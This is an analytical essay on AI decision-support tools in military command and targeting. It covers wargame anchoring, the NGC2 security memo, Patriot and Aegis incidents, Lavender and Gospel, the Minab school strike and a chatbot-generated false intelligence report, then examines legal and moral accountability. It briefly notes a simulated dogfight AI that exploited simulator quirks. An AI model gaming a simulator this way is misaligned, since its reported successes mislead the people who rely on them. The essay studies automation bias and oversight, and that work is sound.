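On 18 July, students on a course for theatre-level staff officers played a wargame set in the Pacific. One team had an AI tool, Donovan, which the organisers had discouraged it from using at the outset because of lessons from earlier experiments. The team asked Donovan for a plan as soon as the rules allowed. The plan looked sound but took no account of limited resources, which the players realised only 30 minutes into the game. Even then, one of them defended it, saying, "The machine said it was okay." Wilcox and Metcalf write that the team nearly lost the game because it was slow to adjust.

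They attribute the delay to anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a first suggestion even after there is reason to abandon it. This kind of fault is easy to check for, but the team evidently didn't look for it before starting to play.

In the other exercise, on 1 July, army strategists in training proposed US policy after a Chinese cyberattack. Neither the students nor Donovan's output brought up Taiwan, which the scenario hadn't mentioned but the lead facilitator considered important. Wilcox and Metcalf take this as evidence that language models can't reason about situations without precedent. The exercise doesn't support so broad a conclusion, because the students missed Taiwan too, and the model's training data, which included a large share of the world's writing about China, certainly covered it. It seems more likely that the output stayed within the users' framing, which would still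 disappoint a staff that hoped the tool would find their blind spots. The students' final policy was far less aggressive than the tool's first recommendation, so that recommendation can't have anchored them very firmly.

Wilcox and Metcalf call the evidence anecdotal, and they don't report how often teams without AI became attached to a bad first idea. GPT-4o was already more than a year old, but some of their advice would apply to any model, such as thinking about a problem before asking the tool about it, and working without the tool for a while when the staff starts to lose its grasp of the plan.

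### The Army's memo on its new command system

The US Army's Next Generation Command and Control system (NGC2) is meant to connect soldiers, sensors, vehicles and commanders with data in real time. Palantir and Anduril, a defence technology company, are among the firms building it. On 5 September 2025, Gabriele Chiulli, the Army official responsible for authorising the prototype, signed an internal memo about its security. Stone, reporting for Reuters, quotes the memo's complaint that "we cannot verify that the software itself is secure". The Army also could not control what each user saw or monitor what users did. According to the Sunday Guardian, Chiulli concluded that an adversary might gain lasting, undetectable access, and that the Army should therefore treat the system as "very high risk".

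Anduril replied that the report described an outdated version, and Palantir that nobody had found vulnerabilities in its own platform. Pomerleau reports in *Army says it's mitigated 'critical' cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype* that the Army said it had dealt with several of the risks. The U.S. Army's *Army leaders* declared the system "ready to scale" after a large experiment in July 2026. All these claims come from the programme's builders and customer. The memo is better evidence about the September 2025 prototype, because its author had official access and was writing for colleagues instead of the public, but it doesn't show what condition the system was in a year later.

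The memo deals with security, not with whether the system's recommendations were sound, but security affects their soundness. If an intruder can change a fuel figure without anyone noticing, even a faultless optimiser will produce a plan that runs out of fuel. And if a headquarters has no record of what its users did, nobody can later tell whether an officer read a warning or clicked past it.

### Smaller staffs and lost skills

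The War on the Rocks essay on headquarters argues that AI should make staffs smaller. A headquarters with fewer people needs less equipment and emits fewer radio signals, so it can disperse and is harder for drones and long-range artillery to find. The essay proposes cutting mainly the posts that produce information, keeping the experienced officers who can challenge it, and testing the smaller staff in one headquarters first.

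It also identifies two dangers. Officers may trust polished output that they did not produce and cannot easily check, and a staff that stops planning by hand may be unable to do so when the network fails or the data becomes unreliable. Checking plans and writing them are different skills. An officer who reviews machine-written plans every day may stay good at spotting an impossible timetable, yet be slow and clumsy at writing a plan from scratch. A small staff also has fewer people to take over if it loses the head of a section.

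The proposal is easier to defend for the first few years than for later ones. Today's experienced officers learned what a believable supply estimate looks like by producing hundreds of them as captains. If software produces the estimates from now on, the headquarters will keep its experts until they retire but may not train their successors. Wilcox and Metcalf similarly argue that routine reliance on machines may weaken judgement that takes a career to build. However, captains also spend many hours assembling slides, which teaches them very little, and they might learn more from testing plans instead.

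This argument is about a likely loss, which has not yet been measured. A headquarters could start measuring it by turning the tool off halfway through an exercise, recording how long its staff take to finish and what faults the plan contains, and comparing both with the results from a year earlier.

An enemy using decoys may test those skills first. According to the War on the Rocks essay, Chinese procurement documents present decision-support systems partly as a way to make up for perceived weaknesses in the officer corps. An army that buys the tools for this reason will have fewer people able to notice when they are wrong.

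### Patriot and Aegis crews

Air-defence crews have relied on automated assessments for decades. Patriot, a land-based missile system, and Aegis, a shipborne one, use mostly conventional software to classify what their radars detect. Both can also fire automatically, so they go further than decision support. Their accidents are still informative because official investigators had access to the crews and records, and published their findings.

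On 3 July 1988, the crew of the US cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner that they had mistaken for a fighter, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis system correctly showed the aircraft climbing, but some of the crew reported that it was descending towards them. The US Navy's inquiry, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, found that the system had worked as designed and that sailors under stress had unconsciously distorted the data to fit the attack they expected.

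During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot crews accepted incorrect classifications from their software and shot down two friendly aircraft. On 23 March, a battery classified a returning British Tornado as an anti-radar missile, and the crew fired, killing both airmen. On 2 April, Patriot missiles killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18 that the system had misidentified as a ballistic missile. The British inquiry into the Tornado's loss found several causes, including a fault in the aircraft's identification equipment and classification rules that covered anti-radar missiles worldwide instead of matching the threat from Iraq.

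The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that Patriot crews had learned to trust the software under procedures meant for heavy missile attacks. In Iraq, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, while Patriot batteries engaged nine ballistic missiles. With so many more friendly flights than missiles, even rare false alarms could outnumber the real threats, as in the example of 20 launchers among 1,000 vehicles.

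More distrust of the machine might have saved the Tornado, but it would not have saved the airliner, because the crew of the Vincennes needed to believe their screens. Neither crew could tell, within minutes or less, which evidence to believe. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who worked on Patriot for the US Army, concluded that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice a fully automatic one. If he is right, an army that uses AI to get by with less expertise may be removing the human control it promises to keep.

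### Lavender and Gospel

The main public account of Israel's targeting systems in Gaza comes from six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers, whose testimony was published in April 2024 by two affiliated news outlets, +972 Magazine and Local Call. The officers said that one system, Lavender, rated residents of Gaza on how likely they were to be militants and had at one stage marked as many as 37,000. Another system, Gospel, recommends buildings and other structures as targets. The National's *AI at war in Iran* (2026) repeats reports that intelligence staff at times spent just 20 seconds verifying a target before authorising a strike.

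The officers said those seconds were mainly for confirming that the target was male. This check would catch an error only if the software had selected a woman. The officers also said the army had examined a random sample of several hundred names and found about 90% correct. If that rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people on it had no such connection to an armed group.

The Israeli military denied much of this in a statement to the Guardian. It said that it does not use an AI system to identify terrorists or to predict whether a person is one, that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and that analysts must examine each target independently. The two descriptions of the software may differ less than they seem to, because a database that combines sources could also produce a ranking. The descriptions of the checking are harder to reconcile.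 Analysts could have spent only 20 seconds on a target despite the rule, so the rule is not evidence of what they did. No public inquiry has examined the logs that could show how long they took.

The military has been more open about Gospel. It said in 2023 that the aim was a complete match between the machine's recommendation and a person's identification. High agreement would be hard to interpret, however, because it could result either from an accurate machine or from analysts approving whatever they received.

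### The strike on the school at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran, US missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab, killing more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. The school stood less than 100 yards from a Revolutionary Guard naval base, on land that had been part of the base until it was walled off between 2013 and 2016.

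Few official findings are public. WBOI's *New report details airstrike on Iranian school* (2026) reports NPR's confirmation that a preliminary Pentagon inquiry held the United States responsible for the strike. A UN-backed mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the attack was a war crime, which is a legal conclusion rather than a technical one. In October, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that the full inquiry had been nearly complete for months and that senior officials planned to withhold it until after the elections. Most of what the public knows about the causes therefore comes from unnamed officials.

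The evidence is strongest for a failure of data. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which draws on the Los Angeles Times, reports that an analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 and recorded them in a digital tool. The tool was not connected to the official target database, which dates from the 1980s, still depends heavily on manual entry and is years overdue for replacement. The database still listed the site as a naval facility, so anyone who consulted it would have got the same wrong answer, with or without AI. The imagery was also seven years old. Such problems predate Maven. In Syria in the mid-2010s, some target data was 10 or 20 years out of date.

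There is no public evidence that a model mislabelled the school. Former officials cited in Albergotti (2026), *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, say the compound probably came from a target list that people had compiled over decades. heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* also reports that a chatbot apparently had no decisive part in selecting the target. Albergotti suggests that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, because comparing old and new images, or a simple internet search, could have revealed the school. This is plausible, but somebody would have had to request the comparison, and it is unclear whether anyone did.

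AI may have contributed in a less direct way. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, summarising a Bloomberg investigation, reports that some staff at US Central Command expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying deficiencies in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. After the attack, it built tools to re-examine the intelligence behind a target. If both accounts are right, the software worked as Palantir intended, but staff took the absence of a warning as a sign that the intelligence had been checked. That would be the kind of error of omission that the aircraft experiments could not measure.

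Human review also failed, though accounts differ on how. Libnanews (2026) relays a CNN report, citing three sources, that senior commanders bypassed database warnings that target intelligence was severely out of date. According to the Los Angeles Times, the analyst's observations never reached commanders. Both accounts can be true, since a warning that a record is old is different from a note that the site has changed. US procedure also includes vetting, an optional check of the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official told the newspaper that skipping vetting on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable, but it remains unclear whether it was done.

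The officials who spoke to Bloomberg said the order for an overwhelming opening assault had shortened the time for finalising targets, and also mentioned cuts to the staff who work on protecting civilians. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes this as ten times what was possible before Maven. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said humans kept the final authority over what to attack and when, according to the New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*.

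Albergotti's sources are probably right that people caused the underlying mistake. But a headquarters that can strike ten times as many targets in a day must also check ten times as many old records, and the reports describe fewer people and less time to do it. Lawfare makes the more general point that AI magnifies old sources of error as well as creating new ones. In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), Steven Feldstein, a former US diplomat now at the Carnegie Endowment, observes that the targeting systems serve mainly to generate as many potential targets as possible. They don't address whether striking more of them will win the war.

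### A chatbot and a Chinese ship

In a second case from the same war, a language model was used for ordinary staff work, and this time the model itself seems to have been wrong. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, CNN, 2026) describes an intelligence report that circulated across the US military in the spring and claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme.

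Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* summarises the account CNN's sources gave. An analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence on a Chinese ship's cargo. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the material. The analyst then used AI again to format the findings as a standard intelligence report, and sent it out. Armed personnel were preparing to board and aircraft were in the air when officials looked more closely at the report and discovered how the analyst had produced it.

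The second use of AI, to reformat the chatbot's answer as a standard report, may have done as much damage as the first. A chatbot's answer on an analyst's screen invites some doubt, but commanders are used to treating a report in the standard format as reliable. The reformatting hid the answer's source without adding any evidence. Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China* cites intelligence experts who say the US government has no single standard for verifying AI-generated information.

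The testimony is anonymous, the Pentagon did not respond to CNN, and CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying. The account also leaves open whether the intercepts were misleading or the chatbot made up the link. Human review did work, but only just before the boarding, and nothing in the account suggests that a routine check prompted the review.

### Why nobody can calculate an error rate

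Calculating a tool's error rate requires the number of wrong recommendations and the total number of recommendations, and neither is public. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, the White House reported that more than 13,000 targets were struck in the first 38 days of the war and claimed that all were legitimate. That total doesn't show how many strikes began with a recommendation from Maven, how many recommendations officers rejected, or how many missiles hit something other than what the database listed.

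Secrecy affects the count of errors more than any other factor. The Bureau of AI's *Project Maven AI detection preceded a 2019 U.S. strike in Syria* summarises a case in which Maven detected a vehicle carrying a farm worker and two friends, and a ground commander called in an attack. The friends died and the worker lost an arm. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. Maven may have detected the vehicle correctly, and somebody may have misjudged who was inside, but without the review outsiders can't tell whether the model or the people made the mistake.

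The errors that become public are a biased sample. Journalists investigate a ruined school, but nobody may ever report a missile strike on an empty warehouse that the database listed as a depot. Casualty figures also omit bad recommendations that an officer stopped and real targets that the software missed.

Before-and-after comparisons avoid some of these gaps but introduce others. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an analysis for the monitoring group Airwars, examined Maven's early use in Somalia and found no evidence that it had reduced harm. US strikes and civilian deaths there rose after Maven was introduced. Changes in US policy contributed to the rise, so the figures can't show that Maven caused it, but they do count against the claim that AI targeting had already made strikes safer for civilians.

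The Pentagon could publish an estimate of how often it struck the wrong target without revealing its target list. Reviewers could choose 300 of the 13,000 struck targets at random, re-examine each with current information, and release only the number of mistakes. If they found none, they could be 95% confident that the true rate was below about 1%, which would still allow for as many as 130 wrong targets. This would measure the mistakes that officers missed. To measure the tool's own mistakes, reviewers would also need a sample of the recommendations that officers rejected, which a headquarters has only if its software saves them.

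## Who is accountable for a decision based on an output nobody could check

A commander who doesn't know a system's error rate has little basis for deciding how far to rely on its recommendation, but must still answer for the decision. Lieutenant General Vipul Shinghal, a deputy chief of the Indian Army, described the resulting dilemma at a conference in New Delhi in 2026, The New Indian Express reports. He said that an AI system can recommend a strike within seconds of a sensor detecting something. A commander who doesn't act "may lose the opportunity and may be questioned about it later", but one who acts and turns out to be wrong has no "moral buffer", because lives are at stake and he remains morally responsible.

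An officer risks more blame for ignoring a recommendation than for following a bad one. A superior can easily ask why the officer ignored it, since the software may have recorded when it appeared. An officer who followed bad advice can at least say that the system recommended it. Someone who worries more about the inquiry than about the victims will therefore tend to follow the tool. Shinghal argues that blaming the system's recommendation has no moral weight as an excuse.

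He gave the example of a system that detects movement where only enemy troops are supposed to be and recommends a strike, although civilians are being evacuated through the area. The commander pauses to ask what information the system lacks. The commander is right to ask, but asking helps only if somebody can answer before the decision is due.

"The tool recommended it" may accurately explain how a decision was made without justifying it. In *Peering Inside the Black Box* (2026), an essay in the Australian defence publication The Forge, Carroll notes that Australian military ethics doctrine expects leaders to be able to justify their decisions to subordinates, peers and the public. He argues that commanders who cannot explain why a system reached its conclusion may be unable to meet that standard.

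### Three versions of a strike on the southern woods

The law of war barely regulates where a brigade crosses a river. If the crossing fails and soldiers drown, the commander answers mainly to the army, through an inquiry or military discipline. The rules on attack exist largely to protect civilians, so they would apply to the river example only if it involved an attack.

Suppose the staff proposes shelling the southern woods to stop the 12 launchers shown on the map from firing on the bridge. Only one of the 12 symbols marks a launcher. The others mark tractors and vans belonging to families sheltering under the trees. The commander approves the attack, and it kills 15 members of those families. How much the commander is to blame depends on why nobody found out about the families.

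1. The commander could have checked. A drone was ready and needed 20 minutes to fly over the woods. There were two hours to spare, and nobody sent it.
2. There was no time to check. The tool warned that the launchers were about to fire on soldiers who were already on the water. The drone still needed 20 minutes, and the commander had three.
3. Nobody could have checked. There was plenty of time, but the trees hid the vehicles and the enemy held the ground. The tool had identified the launchers from a pattern in radio signals that no analyst could interpret, so another week would have made no difference.

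### What the law requires in each version

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty that contains many of the rules on attack, requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target and to take all feasible precautions to limit civilian harm. The United States has not joined the treaty but accepts many of its rules as customary law.

Under the second test, that of the reasonable commander, courts judge a decision by what the person could reasonably have believed at the time, even if the belief turned out to be false. Trabucco and Larsen (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Command and Control*, a study written for Danish policymakers, trace this idea to the trial of Lothar Rendulic, a German general who devastated northern Norway in 1944 because he expected a Soviet advance that never came. A tribunal at Nuremberg held that this destruction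 was not criminal, given the information he had, though it convicted him of other crimes. In the *Galić* case of 2003, the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia applied a similar standard to civilian casualties, asking what a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's circumstances would have expected, making reasonable use of the available information.

The third test is command responsibility, which covers crimes that other people commit. Under the Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court, military commanders are liable for crimes by forces under their effective control if they knew or should have known about the crimes and failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or punish them.

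| | Could have checked | Had no time to check | Nobody could have checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feasible precautions | Not met, because the drone was available | Probably met if the enemy imposed the deadline, but not if the headquarters caused it | Probably not met if the output was the only evidence |
| Reasonable commander | Hard to satisfy | Easier to satisfy, given what the commander knew in those three minutes | Depends on what the commander knew about the tool |
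| Command responsibility | Possible if officers committed a crime by ignoring the need to check, and the commander should have known | Possible if officers committed a crime and the commander knew that the pace ruled out proper checks | Possible if officers committed a crime and the commander had ignored warnings about the tool |

In the second version, an investigator would want to know why the commander had only three minutes. If the launchers had appeared without warning, the commander may have been unable to do more. But if the map had shown the 12 symbols since morning and the headquarters did nothing about them until soldiers were on the water, an earlier check was feasible. The ICRC notes that militaries already recognise "tactical patience", or deliberately slowing the tempo, as a way to reduce civilian casualties. An army that buys a tool to make decisions faster may give up some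 of that patience.

In the third version, the commander is still accountable because, although the law can't require a check that nobody could make, the commander could have decided not to shell the woods. Additional Protocol I requires attackers to presume, in case of doubt, that a person is a civilian. The ICRC considers that anyone who relies solely on one system's output to decide whether a target is lawful is unlikely to meet the legal obligation to assess information from all available sources. The commander therefore needed separate evidence, such as a prisoner's statement or a rocket seen leaving the woods. An output that nobody can check may still add to such evidence, much as an anonymous tip does.

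Whether the commander acted reasonably in the third version depends partly on what the brigade knew about the tool. Anyone who knew that nobody had tested it in woodland should have doubted the 12 symbols. A commander who knew only that the army had approved it might have had more reason to believe them. On its own, this standard would favour commanders who know little about their tools. Trabucco and Larsen recommend that Danish commanders receive enough information about a system's training, testing and risks to meet the standard. They also argue that a commander who has reasonable doubts about a system's reliability must stop using it, even if higher headquarters has ordered its use. That would be hard for a brigade that has given up the planners who could work without the system.

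The standard may also change as the tools improve. Trabucco and Larsen expect people to demand more certainty in targeting, which could make some commanders overcautious and others too trusting. Courts might eventually find a commander unreasonable for not consulting a tool with a good record. Shinghal's officer, questioned for failing to act on a recommendation, already faces an informal version of this judgment.

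Command responsibility doesn't apply directly to a tool's mistakes, because software is not a subordinate and can't commit a crime. It can apply to the officers who use the tool. A commander who sees every evening that officers approved each target after 20 seconds, as officers reportedly did with Lavender, can hardly claim ignorance. Trabucco and Larsen doubt that a 20-second check serves the purpose of requiring a human to authorise each attack. They also reject the defence that a system had recommended the target, because people in the chain of command still authorised the strike.

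Somebody must have committed a crime before a superior can be liable for it. War crimes generally require intent or, in some cases, recklessness, and the *Galić* judgment excluded mere negligence for the crime of attacking civilians. An officer who carelessly but honestly believed the map may have failed to take feasible precautions without committing a war crime. In that case, the commander has no crime to answer for either. The army can still discipline them both, and the state may owe compensation, but the families may never see anyone convicted. The same thing could have happened with paper maps, but AI may make it more common. The ICRC warns that these systems could make individual criminal responsibility harder to enforce.

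### Is there a responsibility gap?

Some philosophers argue that because of a machine's part in certain harms, no human can fairly be held responsible for them, whatever the courts do. They call this a responsibility gap, a term Andreas Matthias introduced in 2004. He argued that people are responsible for a machine's behaviour only if they can predict and control it well enough. A machine that learns follows rules that no programmer wrote, so its makers and operators may lack that control.

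Robert Sparrow argued in 2007 that nobody could fairly be held responsible if an autonomous weapon committed what would otherwise be a war crime. The programmer may have warned of the risk, the commander's order did not determine what the weapon did, and punishing a machine makes no sense. Sparrow concluded that using these weapons would be unethical, because a just war requires that someone can be held responsible for the deaths.

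A decision-support system differs because a person must act on its output. In the first version of the strike there is clearly no responsibility gap, since the commander could have sent the drone. The third version looks more like what Matthias had in mind, because neither the staff nor the developer could have predicted that radio signals from the woods would produce 11 false launchers. But even though nobody knew why the tool had flagged the vans, the commander knew that nobody could check the output and that attacking was a gamble with other people's lives, and chose to attack.

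People may take on responsibility by choosing to rely on a tool. A driver who sets off without knowing whether the brakes work is responsible if they fail and she crashes, even if she could not have predicted where. The argument doesn't depend on anyone being able to see inside the tool, but it does require that the person had a real choice and knew roughly what the risk was.

The second version may meet neither condition. The Oxford philosopher Simpson, in *AlphaGo's Move 37 and Its Implications for AI-Supported Military Decision-Making*, imagines a ship's defence system that must engage 1,000 incoming targets in five seconds while an operator holds down a button to authorise it. She has about five milliseconds per target. She is formally in control, but Simpson doubts she is responsible for the system's mistakes and says it would be exploitative to hold her liable.

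Headquarters staff have more time than that, but they can still lose the choice more slowly. An army may buy a planning tool, cut the posts of the officers who used to plan without it, and then set a pace that only the tool can match. By the night of the crossing, the commander has no practical alternative to the tool. Much of the responsibility for relying on it then belongs to whoever removed the alternatives.

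### "Unpredictable brilliance"

Simpson goes further and argues that even a commander with plenty of time may not be to blame for following a tool, for a reason he calls "unpredictable brilliance".

1. Game-playing programs sometimes win with moves that experts would have rejected. In 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo played Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go. By the program's own estimate, a human had a 1-in-10,000 chance of choosing its 37th move in the second game. Commentators were shocked, but the move came to be seen as decisive.
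2. Military planning tools will sometimes do the same, because they can learn from far more trials than a person, keep track of more facts and need not share human habits.
3. This surprising advice is where the greatest advantage lies, because it can unbalance the enemy.
4. The staff can't confirm such advice by its usual standards. If the plan looked good by those standards, it wouldn't be surprising.
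5. The commander can therefore go only by the tool's general reliability.
6. Establishing that reliability is mainly the job of the people who develop, buy and approve the tool.
7. If the commander uses the tool as instructed, responsibility and any blame rest mainly with them.

Simpson illustrates this with a tool that recommends sending a tank into a town where a commander would normally send infantry on foot. The tool may have calculated that there are probably no enemy infantry nearby and that a tank could reach a vital bridge before the enemy finishes preparing positions there, or it may be wrong. Tanks are vulnerable to infantry in close terrain, so the plan would appear to put the crew at much greater risk, and the commander may not be able to see why the tool recommended it.

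Simpson thinks that commanders would no longer bear the blame or earn the praise for following a tool's recommendations, whether ordinary or surprising. In his view, if commanders knew that a tool achieved the army's objectives at less risk to soldiers and civilians, they would have a duty to follow it. He considers an objection from medicine, that a patient may prefer a treatment whose basis is clear to one that works better. He replies that patients can make that choice for themselves, but commanders may not accept worse results for their soldiers just to have an explanation.

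That reply is strong if the tool is better, but the analogy with Go makes this seem easier to establish than it is. Go has fixed rules, both players can see the whole board, and every game ends with a known result. A later version of AlphaGo learned by playing 4.9 million games against itself. An army can't train a tool on millions of real battles, and a tool trained on simulated ones may learn to exploit the simulator's mistakes. One of Simpson's own examples is an AI that beat a human pilot 5–0 in simulated dogfights. It favoured head-on gun attacks, which pilots avoid because of the high risk of collision. He leaves open how well the simulated wins would predict success in real combat.

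Simpson's chapter in *Responsible Use of AI in Military Systems* (Schraagen, 2024) dates from the first half of 2023, according to the book's preface. AI has improved a great deal since then, so it is now more likely to give surprising but good advice, though such advice is not necessarily easier to distinguish from a mistake.

The fifth step is also doubtful. Even if 180 of a tool's 200 recommendations were sound, that overall record may be a poor guide to how reliable its surprising recommendations are.

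| | Recommendations | Sound | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 180 | 171 | 95% |
| Surprising | 20 | 9 | 45% |
| All | 200 | 180 | 90% |

A commander who knows only the 90% figure would follow surprising advice that is wrong more often than right. Testers could report the two rates separately, but 20 cases are too few for a precise estimate. With nine successes, the true rate could be anywhere from about 23% to 68%.

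The fourth step is too strong because a staff can check parts of a plan that it can't judge as a whole, as at the river. In Simpson's example, a patrol may be able to find out whether there are infantry in the town. His argument therefore applies mainly to plans that still look wrong after the staff has confirmed every part it can.

People also choose a tool's goal, and they can examine that goal without understanding the tool's calculations. AlphaGo would choose a 90% chance of a narrow win over an 89% chance of a large one, and Simpson notes that a design choice like this matters far more outside a game. Suppose one plan gives a 90% chance of crossing the river with 200 casualties, and another gives an 89% chance with 50. A tool designed only to maximize the chance of success would recommend the first. A commander who sees both sets of figures and approves the first plan is accountable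 for accepting the additional casualties, however capable the tool is.

The legal position is also stricter than Simpson's. The ICRC holds that the people who plan, decide on or carry out an attack must make the legal judgements themselves, and that they and their commanders remain responsible for those judgements. Even if Simpson is right about moral blame, a commander who attacks the woods based on the tool's output alone is probably still breaking the law.

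### Buyers, testers and developers

Simpson is right that people outside the headquarters bear a lot of responsibility. Developers choose the training data, testers decide where to try the tool, and buyers decide what it is for. A tester who approved the classifier for woodland without trying it there may be more to blame for the third version of the strike than a commander who had no way of finding out.

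Wood and Rebera agree that using AI can redistribute responsibility but insist that it never eliminates it, and they want armies to manage the redistribution explicitly. Simpson adds that someone can be responsible for a death without being to blame for it. A system might kill a civilian by mistake even though everyone involved took proper care and the expected benefits justified the risk. For autonomous weapons, he requires that the risk to civilians be lower than it would be without the weapon and as low as the technology allows. The same requirement would make sense for a tool that recommends targets.

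States already have a duty to review new weapons. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires them to determine whether the use of a new weapon, means or method of warfare would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. Trabucco and Larsen report that there is no global consensus on whether this covers decision-support systems. They discuss four criteria proposed by the legal scholar Klaudia Klonowska:

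- whether the system could make it harder for a state to comply with the law of war
- whether it is integral to military decisions
- whether it gives commanders something to act on, instead of only presenting information
- whether people intend it to contribute to harm on the battlefield, and whether it can

A tool that proposes shelling the woods would probably meet all four, while one that schedules fuel trucks in the rear would be a harder case. Trabucco and Larsen think ordinary procurement checks can address many of Klonowska's concerns, although they accept that a tool might then receive less legal scrutiny. Procurement officials usually check whether a product works as specified, so somebody would have to make sure the specification included the legal requirements.

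When several organisations share responsibility, each can blame another, as the dispute over Maven and the outdated intelligence at Minab showed. But one party's responsibility need not reduce another's. In the first version of the strike, a careless tester may be fully to blame for approving the tool, but the commander is still fully to blame for leaving the drone on the ground. Records of who approved what would make both failures easier to trace.

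### Why the nearest person may take the blame

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued in 2019 that a human operator with little control over an automated system can end up taking the blame for its failure, which protects the technology and the companies behind it. She called this a "moral crumple zone", after the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. One of her cases was Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected and the crew lost control.

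In a headquarters, the nearest human may be a captain on the night shift who clicked "approve". In the second version of the strike, the record would show her name, the time and a warning that 12 launchers were about to fire, but it might not show that the staff had lost half its analysts the year before. Simpson notes that an arrangement like this could suit a military, which can hold one person liable and avoid responsibility as an organisation.

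Elish's warning and the worry that officers will use the machine as an excuse can both come true in the same case, though they seem to conflict. The captain may say she followed the tool, while the army says she was supposed to supervise it. If an inquiry accepts both statements at face value, it will never reach the people who decided how much time and help she had.

Shinghal's account of meaningful human control suggests a fairer test. According to The New Indian Express, he said that commanders need enough awareness of the situation, adequate time, and the ability to override, abort and intervene. If the captain had all of these and approved the strike without looking, she deserves much of the blame. If her superiors denied her any of them, they share responsibility, and she may deserve no blame.

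### Trained judgement as a safeguard

Wood and Rebera argue that a person needs practical judgement, an idea that goes back to Aristotle, to use an opaque tool responsibly. They mean a trained ability to recognise what matters in a particular situation, including things that no rulebook lists. For example, a targeting system might correctly identify an enemy soldier as a lawful target, while an experienced officer notices that the soldier is bathing and wonders whether to hold fire.

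The default should therefore be not to use an opaque system. A commander should first consider conventional software, help from subordinates or learning more about the tool. Using an opaque system is justified only when the commander would otherwise run out of judgement, which Wood and Rebera treat as a limited resource that fatigue and overload use up and rest restores. They imagine a meter showing how much judgement remains, from 100 down to 0. Someone who has handed tasks to an opaque system should finish the day close to 0, or the delegation was unnecessary. Superiors should keep these systems away from officers whose judgement isn't good enough.

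A default against use would at least make officers think about why they need the tool. The rest of the rule is less convincing, because the commander would turn to the tool when most tired and least likely to notice its mistakes. The rule also depends on tired people knowing how tired they are, and the Australian cadets' high confidence in their wrong answers suggests that self-assessment is a weak safeguard. A commander who plans to finish the day near 0 will also have nothing left if the enemy attacks at dusk, so commanders should probably keep some capacity for judgement in reserve, as armies do with troops.

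Wood and Rebera present their proposal as a complement to technical and institutional safeguards, and it works best in that role. Good judgement might stop a commander from shelling the woods on the basis of 12 symbols on a map, but it can't determine whether the launchers are there.

### Users as handlers

Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, suggests that people who work with opaque systems can develop this judgement by seeing themselves less as tool users and more as dog handlers. A handler can't see into a dog's mind but knows from long familiarity when it is likely to misbehave, and is responsible for what it does off the leash.

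Long before an operation, while developers are training the system, handlers would study its data and mistakes and try to trick or break it. During operations, they would decide whether conditions were suitable and stop using the system if they weren't. Afterwards, they would help technicians find faults and have a say in any retraining. Wood argues that this would close responsibility gaps, because everyone would know beforehand who was answerable for the system.

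Wood also explains where the comparison with dogs fails. The same faulty AI system may be running on many platforms at once, whereas a dog's mistake is limited to that dog. Dogs make mistakes out of fear or excitement, while an AI system's mistakes may come from poisoned data or a programming error and indicate a wider defect. People can also become too attached to machines. Wood cites a report of a bomb-disposal soldier who ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to rescue a robot.

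The proposal should suit some headquarters tools better than others. A sergeant who had spent months watching a classifier mistake shadows for vehicles would have had good reason to doubt the 12 symbols. This kind of intuition depends on frequent feedback, which a classifier's handler can get because somebody can often check whether the vehicles are there. The handler of a planning tool would get much less feedback.

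Commercial language models are even harder for officers to get to know. An army can't include its officers in training a model that a company has already built, and the company may replace it with a new version that has the same name but different faults. Officers would then have to get to know the new version from the start. They could at least repeat a fixed set of questions after each update to see what had changed.

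Appointing a handler also gives an army an obvious person to blame. Wood's handlers have the authority to stop using a system and some influence over how developers repair it. If an army gave them the title and responsibility without those powers, it would create the crumple zone that Elish describes.

### Human advisers are opaque too

People might object that this discussion holds software to an unfair standard. Commanders have always acted on advice from intelligence officers, even though they cannot see inside those officers' heads. Wood makes this point and concludes that trust has never required transparency, so a good record in varied conditions can be enough.

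The usual reply is that a commander can question an officer and hold her to account. If he asks why she believes there are launchers in the woods, she may say that the evidence is a radio pattern and that nobody has seen them, so he learns what is missing. She knows she could lose her job for hiding her doubts, so she has a reason to mention them. If she is often wrong, he can discount her advice or replace her.

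This reply is partly right, because people also make up reasons for their judgements, often without realising it, and a language model will answer as many questions as anyone likes. But an officer can describe what she did, such as reading a report or calling a patrol, and someone else can confirm it, whereas a model may have invented its explanation. Trabucco and Larsen draw a related distinction between drone images, which a human analyst still assesses, and Lavender, which takes over the assessment. They add that opacity prevents people from confirming that the system worked as intended.

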